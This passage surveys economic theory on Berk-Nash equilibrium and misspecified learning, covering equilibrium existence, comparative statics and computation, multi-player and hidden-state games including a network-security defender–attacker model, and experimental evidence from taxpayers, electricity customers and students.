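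A simplified version of an example from Esponda and Pouzo shows the difficulty. A farmer thinks her climate is equally likely to be wet or dry. Rice earns 1 in a wet climate and nothing in a dry one, sorghum does the reverse, and maize earns 2/3 in either. She could also plant a tree whose saplings survive only in a wet climate and whose valuable fruit ripens only in a dry one. If the sapling survived, she would know that the climate was wet and the fruit would never ripen, so she doesn't plant it. She would learn just as much about the climate from growing rice, and might earn something, but if she is impatient she won't give up maize's higher expected earnings to experiment, so she grows maize forever.

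This is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even though the farmer's model contains the truth and her behaviour has settled. With a fixed belief, she would prefer maize to rice and sorghum only if she put the probability of a wet climate between 1/3 and 2/3. But at even odds, for instance, she would expect the sapling to have a one-in-two chance of surviving and, since her belief never changes, its fruit then to have a one-in-two chance of ripening. If the fruit is valuable enough, a one-in-four chance of it is worth more than maize.

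Esponda and Pouzo suggest that economists facing such a problem add small random disturbances, so that the player reaches every state or learns about every action. They concede that this makes no sense where the only way to learn about an action is to take it, and that the concept is then of limited use. Their theorems also do not establish whether behaviour in changing environments settles at all.

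### Infinitely many states

Esponda and Pouzo proved that an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions and the subjective model meets conditions like those in their 2016 paper. They no longer needed random bonuses. They looked for a fixed point among pairs of an occupancy measure and a belief. The sets involved are convex because, if two occupancy measures are optimal under the same belief and have the same shares of states, their average is also optimal under that belief.

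The theorem assumes finitely many states, so it doesn't cover the paper's own example of a saver, whose wealth can be any positive number. Anderson and colleagues, whose extension to continuous actions also allows infinitely many states, explain why the finite proof fails in that case. The proof requires that the best-fit set not change abruptly when the occupancy measure changes slightly. But if the ratio of true to hypothesised probability is unbounded, states where a player spends almost no time can still have a large effect on the divergence.

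Such ratios occur even when the model is correct. Suppose the noise in a series has a standard deviation of 1, and the learner considers every standard deviation down to zero. As the hypothesised value approaches zero, an ordinary observation becomes almost impossible under the hypothesis, and the ratio grows without limit. The Bellman equation may also have no solution when payoffs have no upper or lower limit, and even when it has one, it is hard to show that the solution changes smoothly with the player's belief.

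With an unbounded set of states, the stationarity condition can be impossible to meet. In one example, each value in a series is a times the last one plus noise with variance 1, where a is not negative. If a is below 1, the series has a stationary distribution with variance 1/(1 − a²), which is 1.3 when a is 0.5 and 50 when a is 0.99. If a is 1, the series is a random walk, and its variance grows without limit. It has no stationary distribution, so there is no Berk-Nash equilibrium, even for someone who knows the process exactly. Anderson and colleagues showed that an equilibrium exists in this example only if a is below 1.

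Their general theorems therefore need conditions that keep the state from drifting away. One sufficient condition is that very large states tend to be followed by smaller ones, whatever the player does. Other conditions limit how fast payoffs can grow with the state and how much rarely visited states can contribute to the divergence.

### How equilibria respond to change

Economists often want to know how behaviour would change if, say, people became more patient or a task became harder. When a player has a wrong model, such a change affects her actions both directly and by changing what she comes to believe, and there is usually no formula for the result. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2024) gives conditions under which the direction of the response is still predictable.

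Ghosh defines a positive shock as a change that makes the player choose higher actions at any given belief. The main assumptions ensure that every later effect goes in the same direction. Under every hypothesis, higher states and actions must make high future states more likely, and a higher state must make raising the action more worthwhile. One hypothesis must always fit best, and its parameter must rise when the player spends more time in high states and takes higher actions. A positive shock then raises the lowest and highest parameters that the player can believe in equilibrium. An upward shift in the set of hypotheses she considers has the same effect under similar assumptions.

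Beliefs can amplify the effect of a change, as they do for the saver. If her discount factor were 0.6 instead of 0.9, she would estimate β at 0.32 instead of 0.35. A more patient saver saves more partly because she cares more about the future, and partly because her records make saving look more productive. With a correct model, patience would have no effect on her estimate. The caterer's beliefs dampen the effect of a change instead. A higher cost makes ordinary effort more attractive, but it looks worse the more she relies on it, which limits the shift.

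The usual mathematical tools for such questions require any two distributions to have a least upper bound, the smallest distribution that is higher than both. When states and actions have more than one dimension, some pairs have no least upper bound, so Ghosh used fixed-point methods that don't require one. The paper also derives an upper bound on how much a player can lose by having a wrong model.

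### Computing equilibria

Finding the caterer's equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra, but a problem with hundreds of states needs a computer. In *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, Zhu and Han (2026) propose using linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear function subject to linear constraints. Computers solve these programs efficiently.

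A player who is sure of a hypothesis Qθ can find her best strategy with a linear program. The unknowns η(s, x) are the number of times she expects to be in state s and take action x, with later visits discounted. She chooses them to maximise her total payoff, subject to the constraint that the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it under Qθ. In each state s, her strategy is then to take each action x with probability proportional to η(s, x).

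Zhu and Han combine this with a second set of unknowns, the true occupancy measure m(s, x). The stationarity condition is linear in m, and so is the weighted KL divergence of each hypothesis. Two further requirements link η and m. They must imply the same strategy, and the hypothesis used to compute η must have the smallest divergence under m. The first requirement involves ratios, so the combined problem is no longer linear.

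As Zhu and Han state it, the combined problem requires η to satisfy the constraints of the first program but not to maximise the payoff. Every strategy satisfies those constraints, so the problem must also require maximisation to describe equilibria correctly. Their player must also settle on a single hypothesis, and if the list of hypotheses is finite, such an equilibrium may not exist. For example, if the monopolist considered only the demand curves 40 − 3p and 37 − 3.5p, each would lead her to a price at which the other fits better.

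Zhu and Han also propose a two-level program. The lower level finds an optimal strategy for each hypothesis, and the upper level selects the hypothesis with the smallest divergence under its own optimal strategy. They state that any solution is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the monopolist with her full range of demand curves is a counterexample (with sales rounded to a fine grid, since they assume finitely many states). If she believes that average sales are 40 − 3.33p, both prices look equally good, so always charging 2 is optimal. The divergence is then 0.22, compared with 0.52 in the equilibrium, where she charges 10 in one period out of 36. The program's solution is therefore to always charge 2, which is not an equilibrium because her sales would then lead her to switch to 10. The program compares beliefs under different behaviour, while an equilibrium belief must fit best given what the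 player actually does.

To make the calculation more stable, Zhu and Han add a reward for randomising. The player then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(value ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the reward. In a one-period choice between two actions, this has the same effect as the logistic bonuses in the monopolist example. Each hypothesis now has exactly one best strategy, which changes smoothly with the hypothesis. The smoothing doesn't remove the problem with the two-level program, because the method still compares each hypothesis under its own strategy.

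Zhu and Han's online learning algorithm treats the hypotheses like slot machines with unknown payouts. It repeatedly picks one, follows the strategy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, measures how badly the hypothesis fits, and gradually picks the better-fitting ones more often. They tested it on a problem with three states, two actions and four hypotheses, made by mixing the true probabilities with 5, 15, 30 and 45 per cent random noise. Over 1,500 rounds, the algorithm picked the most accurate hypothesis about 82 per cent of the time. But the hypothesis with the least noise fits best whatever the player does, so the test doesn't include the feedback between behaviour and belief that makes Berk-Nash equilibria hard to compute.

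## Several learners, hidden states and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A saver's choices affect her wealth, but she is the only one learning. In a game, the other players are learning too, so each player's environment changes as the others revise their beliefs. Each player may also have private information that the others can only guess at.

### Players who treat others as fixed

Players in the 2016 theory treat each other's behaviour as constant, even while they are all learning. Esponda and Pouzo note that if all actions are public, players can track how often the others take each one, and so predict their behaviour correctly once play settles. But a player who knew how the others learn could exploit their mistaken assumption that behaviour is constant.

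The two firms in the earlier example each sell 12 − 2p + q units on average, where p is a firm's own price and q its competitor's. Suppose both now understand demand. The best reply to a price q is 3 + q/4, and in the Nash equilibrium both charge 4 and each earn 32. Now suppose one firm knows that its competitor always learns to charge the best reply to the prices it has seen. If the first firm holds its price at 4.29, the competitor learns to charge 4.07, and the first firm earns 32.14.

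Play has settled on prices that are not a Nash equilibrium. The first firm could earn 32.29 for a while by cutting its price to 4.02, but it doesn't because the competitor would notice and cut its price too.

To predict such behaviour, an economist must specify what the first firm believes about how its competitor learns. If the competitor suspects that the first firm is steering it, its belief about the first firm's belief matters too, and so on. Esponda and Pouzo describe this as an infinite regress. Nash and Berk-Nash equilibrium both avoid it by having players respond only to how the others actually play.

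### Two overconfident partners

Players can make each other's mistakes worse even when they don't try to influence each other. Ba and Gindin (2023), in *A multi-agent model of misspecified learning with overconfidence*, study two overconfident people who choose how much effort to put in while they learn about their environment. The two people get worse results than they expect, so they come to underestimate either something they share, such as the quality of their project, or each other's ability.

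Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which each partner's output is

(ability + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂) × return + noise

where a₁ and a₂ are the two efforts. The last term in the brackets makes each partner's effort more productive when the other works harder. Suppose that ability and the return are both 1, and that an effort a costs a². Partners who knew this would each make an effort of 1 and earn 3 on average. Now suppose one partner is certain that ability is 2 and tries to learn the return. Her mistake depends on how the other partner behaves.

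| The other partner | Other partner's effort | Return she believes in | Her effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes an effort of 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Has a correct model and responds to her effort | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Is as overconfident as she is | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

In the first row she makes the same kind of mistake as the overconfident worker who works alone. In the second row, her partner sees her working less and reduces his own effort. Their joint effort then accounts for less of the output, so her error about ability matters more and she lowers her estimate of the return again. In the third row he also underestimates the return, and each partner earns only 2.09.

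Ba and Gindin call such learning mutually reinforcing. One partner's response to his own overconfidence can instead make the other's error smaller. In a 2021 version of the paper, Ba and Gindin proved that under certain conditions beliefs and efforts converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

They also found that overconfidence can make both partners better off, although in their model it can't benefit a person working alone. People who share the benefits of their work usually do too little of it, and a mistake that makes them work harder can correct this. Suppose two neighbours look after a shared garden in which 60 per cent of the plants would thrive without care. They save a share of the remaining plants equal to the sum of their efforts. Each neighbour's payoff is the share of all plants that thrive minus the square of his own effort.

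With correct beliefs, each makes an effort of 0.2 and gets 0.72, although each would get 0.76 if both made an effort of 0.4. Now suppose each thinks his natural skill adds 8 percentage points to the share of plants that thrive, when it adds nothing. The garden does worse than he expects, so he concludes that fewer plants would thrive without care. Both can settle on the belief that only 40 per cent would, and on an effort of 0.3 each. Then 84 per cent of the plants thrive, as both expect, and each gets 0.75.

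### A tiny error about others

In these examples each partner knows how hard the other works. In 2023 Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto studied players who see only a shared result and must infer what the others did. As Esponda and Pouzo describe the model, the players try to learn one unknown number and may be wrong about a second, which they never question. In the main case, each player assumes that the others share all her beliefs. In every period she works out the Nash equilibrium under those beliefs, plays her part in it, and assumes that the others play theirs. She then updates her belief about the unknown number from the result, her own action and her guess about the others' actions.

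Murooka and Yamamoto found that, under some technical conditions, the players' beliefs have no chance of staying near the truth if there is even an arbitrarily small error about the second number.

For example, two herders share a pasture, and neither can see the other's herd. Each unit of livestock reduces the quality of the grass by h. The true value of h is 3, but the herders know only that it is between 2 and 4. A herd of size a earns its owner 5a − a²/2, and each herder also bears the full loss in grass quality, so the best herd size is 5 − h, whatever the other herder does. If both start with the same belief about h and make no errors, their herds are always equal, as they assume, and they learn that h is 3.

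Suppose one herder thinks the ungrazed pasture is slightly better than it is, so she overestimates the damage and puts h at 3.01, while her neighbour still puts it at 3. The difference grows. By the time she believes 3.1 and he believes 2.9, she keeps 1.9 units and he keeps 2.1. Together they keep 4, which reduces the grass by 12. But she assumes that he keeps 1.9 as she does, so she divides 12 by 3.8 and estimates h at 3.16. He assumes a total of 4.2 and estimates it at 2.86.

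Each has moved further from the truth. She attributes the damage done by his extra animals to a higher h, and he takes the grass she has spared as evidence of a lower h. Eventually she is certain that h is 4 and keeps 1 unit, while he is certain that h is 2 and keeps 3. If they could count each other's animals, her original error would barely matter.

### Agents in a network

*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) considers larger groups in which each agent observes the combined effect of its neighbours' actions but not how that effect arises. For example, two companies might send data over a shared link. A company that sends x units and measures a delay of y earns 12x − x² − xy, and the delay equals the amount the other company sends, plus noise. In the Nash equilibrium, each company sends 4 units and earns 16 on average.

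Suppose each company wrongly assumes that the delay has a fixed average and is unrelated to the other company. Zhu and Han show that the Berk-Nash and Nash equilibria still coincide, because each company learns the true average delay and responds to it exactly as an informed company would.

They also consider an agent who thinks the delay is proportional to the average action of some of its neighbours. They conclude that this agent responds too little to the neighbours it leaves out, so the equilibrium differs from Nash, but this doesn't follow from their definition. Suppose two neighbours send 2 and 4 units and the agent watches only the first. The delay averages 6, so the best-fitting factor is 3. The agent correctly predicts 3 × 2 = 6 and makes the same choice as a fully informed agent. It would err only if its model ruled out a factor as high as 3, or if its neighbours' actions varied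 so that no single factor fitted all the data.

Zhu and Han also suggest that a third party could steer such agents by slightly distorting what they observe, which they call cognitive arbitrage. If someone added 3 to every delay the two companies measured, each would send 3 units instead of 4. Both would then earn 18 instead of 16, because each had been ignoring the delay it caused the other. The trick works on anyone who trusts the distorted measurements, whether or not they use a simplified model of the network.

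### A game with a hidden state

So far the players have only had to learn how their world works. In many games they also need to know its current state. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, adapted Berk-Nash equilibrium to a game of this kind, in which one player defends a computer network and the other attacks it.

The hidden state is the number of servers the attacker controls. In each period the attacker either tries to take over another server or waits, and the defender either restores all the servers or waits. Intrusions harm the defender more when they affect more servers, but restoring the servers interrupts the service. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions, while the defender sees only security alerts, which ordinary users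 can also set off.

The defender therefore needs a belief state, a probability for each possible number of affected servers. Suppose there is one server and she thinks the attacker controls it with probability 0.1. She also thinks that, if he doesn't, he has a 10 per cent chance of taking it over this period, which raises her probability to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. An alert then arrives. If alerts occur in 80 per cent of periods with an intrusion and 20 per cent of periods without one, Bayes' rule gives

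(0.19 × 0.8) ÷ (0.19 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.2) = 0.48

Had she thought that the attacker was inactive, the same alert would have raised her probability of an intrusion only from 0.1 to 0.31. In the tests by Hammar and colleagues, an intrusion on one server costs 1 per period, an unnecessary restoration also costs 1, and a necessary one brings a gain of 1. With these costs, and considering only the current period, she should restore the server if the probability of an intrusion is above 1/3. She would therefore restore it in the first case and wait in the second. A wrong belief about how the game works thus leads to a wrong belief state, and then to a wrong action.

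When both players have correct models, this game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both choose optimally at every belief state. But Hammar and colleagues found that computing it quickly becomes impractically slow as the number of servers or possible alerts grows. Real networks also change, so the players' models may be out of date.

### The learning loop

Hammar and colleagues therefore let both players learn during the game, using a method they call conjectural online learning. A conjecture is a hypothesis about the parameters of the game, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, and the true parameters may not be among those a player considers. The defender also has a conjecture about how many periods ahead the attacker plans. In each period she goes through these steps:

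1. She sees the latest alerts and updates her beliefs about the parameters and the attacker's planning by Bayes' rule. She then draws one conjecture at random from each belief, with the probabilities that the belief assigns.
2. She updates her belief state, using the strategy she currently attributes to the attacker.
3. She works out what the attacker would do if her conjectures were true.
4. She looks a fixed number of periods ahead, finds the best plan for those periods, and takes its first action. To value what comes later, she assumes that she will return to a simple base strategy, such as restoring the servers whenever an intrusion seems at least 75 per cent likely.

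The attacker follows a similar loop, but has no need to guess the state or how far ahead the defender plans.

Engineers call the last step rollout. Under the player's own conjecture, it never does worse than the base strategy. Hammar and colleagues also prove a bound for a player whose conjectures correctly predict the game over the periods she plans for. Her remaining error is at most

2γ^ℓ ÷ (1 − γ)

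times the error of the base strategy, where ℓ is the number of periods she looks ahead and γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, this is one half. But the tests used a discount factor of 0.99 and mostly a lookahead of one period, for which the bound is 198 times the original error. It falls below the original error only when she looks more than 500 periods ahead, and the computing time grows exponentially with the lookahead. The bound is therefore little help in explaining how well the method performs in practice.

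### Convergence of beliefs but not of play

In a game with a hidden state, how well a conjecture fits depends on which belief states the player passes through. Hammar and colleagues therefore define an occupancy measure ν over belief states, where ν(b) is the share of time the defender spends in belief state b. The misfit of a conjecture θ is then

K(θ, ν) = Σ ν(b) KL(P(· | b) ‖ Pθ(· | b))

where P is the true distribution of what the player observes next, and Pθ is the distribution under the conjecture. This is the weighted divergence of the 2016 definition, with belief states in place of signals and actions.

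They prove that, over time, each player assigns vanishing probability to conjectures that fit noticeably worse than the best ones, given the belief states visited so far. For conjectures about the game's parameters, the theorem requires the true parameters to stay constant. It also requires that some conjecture allow for every observation that can occur, and that predictions change smoothly with the belief state. As with a single learner, a player may not settle on one conjecture.

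The proof uses the same law of large numbers for martingales as the one for a single learner. It also treats the belief state as a complete summary of the past, so that older alerts don't help predict the next one once the belief state is known. This is true if the defender computes her belief state from the correct model. The proof doesn't address the case where she uses a wrong conjecture, which makes her belief state wrong too, so that older alerts may still contain useful information.

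Hammar and colleagues show what follows if the strategies and the occupancy measure converge, and they define a version of Berk-Nash equilibrium for that case. They do not prove that the players' actions converge.

### Three equilibrium conditions

A pair of strategies and an occupancy measure ν form an equilibrium if each player has a belief over conjectures such that three conditions hold:

- **Bounded rationality.** At every belief state, each player's strategy is the best response to the other's, given the players' beliefs, how far ahead they look and their base strategies.
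- **Consistency.** Each player's belief gives probability one to the conjectures that minimise K(θ, ν).
- **Stationarity.** The strategies and ν are a limit of the learning process, and ν reproduces itself from one period to the next as the defender updates her belief state.

The first condition is weaker than its counterpart in the 2016 definition, because a player with a short lookahead may not find the best strategy even under her own beliefs. The third resembles the stationarity condition for a single decision maker, except that Esponda and Pouzo calculate the movement between states from the true probabilities, whereas Hammar and colleagues calculate it from the average of the defender's conjectures.

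If those conjectures are wrong, the two parts of the third condition can conflict. Suppose the defender is certain that only an intrusion can set off an alert. After an alert she is sure of an intrusion and restores the server, and in the next period she is sure it is safe. Alerts actually follow 20 per cent of these safe periods, but she considers only rates of 30 per cent or more. She will be sure of an intrusion in 0.2/1.2, or 17 per cent, of periods. The stationarity equation uses her conjecture of 30 per cent and requires 0.3/1.3, or 23 per cent, so settled play would fail the condition. Hammar and colleagues' claim that settled play is always an equilibrium therefore needs either the true probabilities in this equation or conjectures that predict the alerts correctly.

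### When the equilibrium is perfect Bayesian

Hammar and colleagues prove that one of their equilibria is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium under two further assumptions:

- Every best-fitting conjecture gives the true probability of every observation, at every belief state.
- Both players look ahead without limit.

The proof starts from the consistency condition, under which each player believes only in best-fitting conjectures. These all predict correctly by the first assumption, so each player evaluates every strategy as she would if she knew the true game. Because both players look ahead without limit, the base strategies no longer matter, and a best response under the bounded-rationality condition is a best response in the true game. This holds from every belief state, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from any point in the game onwards. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires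 players to update their belief states by Bayes' rule, which the defender does by construction.

The first assumption has the same role here as correct specification and strong identification have in linking Berk-Nash equilibrium to Nash equilibrium. It is not enough for the truth to be among the conjectures. For example, a defender who restores her servers at the first sign of trouble never sees what alerts an intrusion on ten servers would produce. Conjectures that differ only about those alerts fit her data equally well, and some of them are wrong about belief states she never reaches, where perfect Bayesian equilibrium still requires optimal choices.

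The converse doesn't hold, because a perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't restrict how often each belief state occurs. Play could follow one without the occupancy measure ever settling. Hammar and colleagues give a one-server example that they say has no equilibrium of their kind. But their own formula gives a valid solution, in which the defender spends half the time in each of two belief states.

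Unlike players in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium can also disagree about the rules of the game. One player may use a single number to describe something that another describes with a hundred.

### When both sides have private information

In the game above, only the defender cannot see the hidden state. The attacker sees her alerts and actions and can work out her belief state, so both players can use that same belief state. If each player has private observations, their belief states diverge. Each player then needs a belief about the other's belief state, a belief about what the other believes about their own, and so on. The same regress arose with the steering firm, but here it arises even if nobody tries to manipulate anyone.

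Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024), in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games*, note that earlier methods avoided the problem by studying games in which the players share some common belief. Their method allows private observations but stops the regress at the first level. Each player has a belief about the hidden state and a list of strategies that her opponent might be using. To predict what he would do under a given strategy, she applies it to her own belief, since she doesn't know his.

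This shortcut can prevent her from learning his strategy even if it is on her list. Suppose the hidden state is high or low with equal probability, and each player gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Her opponent attacks with probability 0.9 if he thinks the state is probably high, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. She considers this strategy and one other, in which he attacks half the time whatever he thinks.

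When her signal is high, she thinks the state is probably high. Applied to her belief state, the true strategy predicts an attack with probability 0.9. But his signal agrees with hers only 58 per cent of the time, so he really attacks with probability

0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.564

| Hypothesis | Predicted chance of attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| His true strategy, applied to her belief state | 0.9 | 0.378 |
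| He attacks half the time | 0.5 | 0.008 |

When her signal is low, the numbers are reversed but the divergences are the same. She becomes certain that he attacks at random, although his true strategy was on her list from the start. Li and colleagues prove that in general her belief concentrates on the strategies that best fit her observations in this sense, even if those strategies are far from the one he uses.

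She could avoid the mistake here by averaging over the signals he might have received. The true strategy would then predict exactly 0.564. This works because the example has only one period, so his belief state depends on a single signal. In a longer game, it depends on everything he has seen and on what he assumes about her, which brings back the regress.

Li and colleagues' equilibrium result covers only a case where this averaging is possible. Chance draws a new state in every period, both players see each other's past actions, and both care only about the current period. If play converges in such a game, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. As in the later paper, convergence is assumed and not proved.

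Private information can help players learn. Esponda and Pouzo point out that players who respond to private signals vary their actions, and this variation can reveal what they would never learn by doing the same thing every time.

### Tests on a virtual network

Hammar and colleagues tested their method using a virtual copy of a company network with 64 servers. They ran ten types of attack on the copy and used about 100,000 measurements of the alerts to build simulations. Four of their five tests took place in simulation and the fifth on the virtual network.

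In the first test, the defender didn't know whether the attacker planned one or two periods ahead. After 5 periods, she became almost certain that he planned one period ahead, which was correct. In the second, she had to learn whether 12 or 9 clients were using the network, and she settled on the correct number, 12, after 18 periods. When the number of clients changed every period, a case the theorem doesn't cover, her belief didn't settle. In both tests, the defender's costs rose with the error in her conjecture.

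In these two tests the true answer was among her hypotheses, so they show ordinary Bayesian learning. In the third test her model was misspecified, because attacks always succeeded but she considered only success rates from 0 to 80 per cent, in steps of 5 points. Her belief again concentrated on the best-fitting rates. A fourth test combined this error with uncertainty about how far ahead the attacker planned. Both beliefs converged, but her belief about planning did so much faster.

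In the fifth test, the pattern of alerts changed after 50 periods. At first, 5 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of attackers set off high-priority alerts. Afterwards, 30 per cent of ordinary users and 80 per cent of attackers did. The defender knew both patterns but not which one applied. Hammar and colleagues compared the method with two fixed settings of Snort, a widely used security program. The method ranked first or second of the three at letting ordinary users through and also at blocking the attacker, while each fixed setting did well at only one. The attacker in this test attacked in every period and didn't learn.

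They also measured how long the method took to converge in simulations with ten servers, and compared it with other methods.

| Method | Hypotheses about attacker's planning | Hypotheses about the game | Minutes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectural online learning | 2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Conjectural online learning | 8 | 1 | 137 |
| Conjectural online learning | 1 | 192 | 30 |
| Conjectural online learning | 4 | 192 | 195 |
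| Neural fictitious self-play | – | – | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | – | – | about 4,800 |
| Repeated best responses | – | – | did not converge |

Extra hypotheses about the attacker's planning slow the method much more than extra hypotheses about the game. Hammar and colleagues caution against comparing it directly with the last three methods, which look for an approximate Nash equilibrium and rest on different assumptions about what players know and can compute. Fictitious play, for example, assumes that players have correct models and unlimited computing power.

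The repeated best responses cycled, with each player in turn adapting to the other's last strategy. Under conjectural online learning, the defender's costs were much steadier. Hammar and colleagues describe this as consistent with convergence to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but steady costs alone don't prove that the strategies had settled or met the three conditions.

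## Evidence from experiments and from taxpayers and consumers

Computer programs played both sides in the tests by Hammar and colleagues, but economists have also studied whether people behave as the concept predicts. This is hard to test because researchers cannot observe which hypotheses a person considers, and almost any stubborn belief fits some subjective model. People who keep making a mistake despite plenty of feedback may also just be inattentive. For a stricter test, researchers can specify the model in advance and check whether people hold the belief within that model that best fits their data. For an even stricter one, they can also check whether people's actions and beliefs influence each other in a way that leads to the predicted equilibrium.

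### A taxpayer with two possible models

An example in Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper yields a prediction precise enough for the sharper test. A woman chooses how hard to work, and her income equals her effort plus a random amount. She sees her income and her tax. The tax is progressive, so the marginal rate (the rate on one extra dollar) is higher than the average rate (her total tax divided by her income). She doesn't realise that the marginal rate depends on her income.

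Esponda and Pouzo compare two models that she might have. In the first, tax is proportional to income:

tax = (θ + noise) × income

The best-fitting θ is her average rate, averaged over the incomes that her effort may produce. In the second, she fits a straight line with an intercept:

tax = θ₁ + θ₂ × income + noise

If the random part of her income is normally distributed, the best-fitting slope θ₂ equals the true marginal rate, again averaged over those incomes.

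Suppose, for example, that her average tax rate is her income in thousands of dollars divided by 240. On $60,000 she pays $15,000, or 25 per cent, and her marginal rate is twice that, 50 per cent. Suppose also that at this income, earning one more dollar takes effort she values at 50 cents, and that this value rises in proportion to her income. She should then aim for $60,000, because the 50 cents she keeps from the last dollar just offsets the effort of earning it.

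If she thinks tax is proportional, she believes she would keep 75 cents of the next dollar, so she works more. As her income rises, her average tax rate rises too, and she stops at $80,000. There she thinks she keeps 67 cents of the last dollar, just enough to make up for the effort of earning it, but she actually keeps 33. After subtracting tax and the dollar value of her effort, she is left with about $26,700 instead of $30,000.

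If she fits a line with an intercept, she ends up at an income of $60,000. From her records there, she estimates that her tax is roughly half her income, minus $15,000, so she thinks a person with no income would receive $15,000 from the government. She is wrong about that, but the slope is right, and only the slope affects her effort.

### Taxpayers and electricity customers

An economist could tell these two models apart by asking people what tax they would owe on incomes they don't have. Someone who earns $60,000 would predict a tax of $20,000 on $80,000 if they think tax is proportional to income, or $25,000 if they fit a line with an intercept. The true tax is $26,700.

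Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, asked more than 4,000 people to forecast the US federal income tax at different incomes, and rewarded accuracy. They tested for two rules of thumb, "ironing" and "spotlighting". People who iron apply their own average rate to every income, as the proportional model implies. People who spotlight forecast taxes along a straight line with the slope of their own marginal rate, as the model with an intercept implies. In the preferred estimate, 43 per cent of the population irons, although the figure ranged from 19 to 46 per cent in one set of checks. They found no evidence of spotlighting.

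Rees-Jones and Taubinsky found the same pattern in an experiment that varied the tax schedule and had participants make decisions for real money. They also calculated that ironing increases the benefits of progressive taxation. People who iron underestimate their marginal rate, so high rates on high incomes do less to discourage them from working.

These forecasts match the best-fitting belief in the proportional model, and guessing would not produce this pattern. But people may not have learned this belief by fitting a model to their records. They could have simply divided last year's tax by last year's income to get an average rate, which explains the forecasts equally well.

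In 2014 the economist Koichiro Ito found a similar error in how households use electricity. Many Californian households pay a higher price for each additional unit once their use passes certain levels. For example, if the first 500 units cost 10 cents each and further units cost 30 cents, a household that uses 600 pays $80. Its average price is about 13 cents, but using one unit less would save it 30 cents. Ito compared households in the same city whose suppliers had different price schedules, and found that their use followed the average price.

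A rival explanation was that households might respond to the marginal price they expect, because they can't foresee which price will apply by the end of the month. Ito found that the average price explained their behaviour better. This supports the predicted action, but, like the tax forecasts, it doesn't show whether households fit a wrong model or just look at the total on the bill.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

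Experimenters can record how beliefs change from round to round. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave 64 students a problem in which 15 out of 100 projects are successes. A computer picks one project at random and tests it, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the project is a success is 41 per cent after a positive test and 4 per cent after a negative one. But 56 per cent of the students answered 80 per cent and 20 per cent. They ignored how rare successes are, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

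The students faced the same problem for 200 rounds, with a new draw each time. After each round they saw the test result and whether the project succeeded, and a record of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen. Their answers didn't affect the data.

Base-rate neglect can be a Berk-Nash equilibrium belief. Suppose a student assumes that positive and negative test results are equally likely to be right, and tries to learn how likely that is. In 100 typical rounds, 29 tests are positive, of which 12 are right, and 71 are negative, of which 68 are right. Since 80 of the 100 results are right, her best-fitting estimate is 80 per cent for both kinds of result, and she will keep giving the same wrong answers however many rounds she sees.

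Most students didn't behave like this. Their average answer after a positive test fell from 64 to 54 per cent, and only 13 per cent answered 80 and 20 in both the first round and the last. Another 64 students did the same task without knowing the share of successes or the test's reliability, so they had to rely on feedback alone. Their average answer ended at 46 per cent, closer to the truth. The whole difference between the two groups came from the students who had started with 80 and 20.

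Esponda and colleagues then changed the task to find out what held those students back. The table gives the average answer after a positive test in round 200; the correct answer is 41 per cent.

| Version of the task | Participants who knew the numbers | Participants who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 46 |
| With a message that the first answer was wrong | 43 | – |
| With a running table of success rates after each test result | 44 | 41 |

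The message and the running table each removed most of the error, although the message contained no data about the projects and the table only summarised what participants had already seen. A participant who was sure that positive and negative results are equally trustworthy would have ignored the table, and 8 per cent of the participants who knew the numbers did answer 80 and 20 throughout.

In another version, participants could lock in their answers at any time and stop following the results. About half of those who knew the numbers did so within 20 rounds, compared with 6 per cent of those who didn't.

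Esponda and colleagues also fitted a simple learning model to the answers. Participants who knew the numbers began with as much confidence as if they had seen 4.2 positive tests, and learned as if they noticed only 10 per cent of the new ones. For those who didn't know the numbers, the estimates were 2.2 tests and 18 per cent. About 59 tests are positive in 200 rounds, so the first group learned as if they had seen only about six. After 200 rounds, their first answer therefore still had a weight of 4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 5.9), or 42 per cent.

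The experiment tests whether errors persist, but not whether beliefs settle on the best fit within a particular model. It rules out a lack of evidence as the cause of the errors, since people who weren't given the numbers learned well from the same kind of data. But it supports two rivals of Berk-Nash equilibrium, inattention and slow learning, because a fixed wrong model can explain only the few people who never adjusted.

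A voting problem gave similar results, with 130 online participants in each of four treatments. Each participant and a computer vote for one of two options. Option 1 pays $6. Option 2 pays $10 with 40 per cent probability and otherwise nothing, but it wins only if both vote for it. The computer votes for option 2 only when that option will pay $10. So although a vote for option 2 looks like a gamble, it always earns either $6 or $10.

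Participants repeatedly saw what other people had earned from each vote. If they had seen only their own earnings, those who voted for option 1 would have received $6 every time and could not have discovered their mistake, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. In the last of 99 rounds, 57 per cent of those who knew the rules voted for option 2, compared with 75 per cent of those who had started without the payoffs or the computer's rule. When Esponda and colleagues described the options in a more complicated way, participants who knew the rules were less confident in their first vote, and the gap shrank to three percentage points (70 against 73 per cent).

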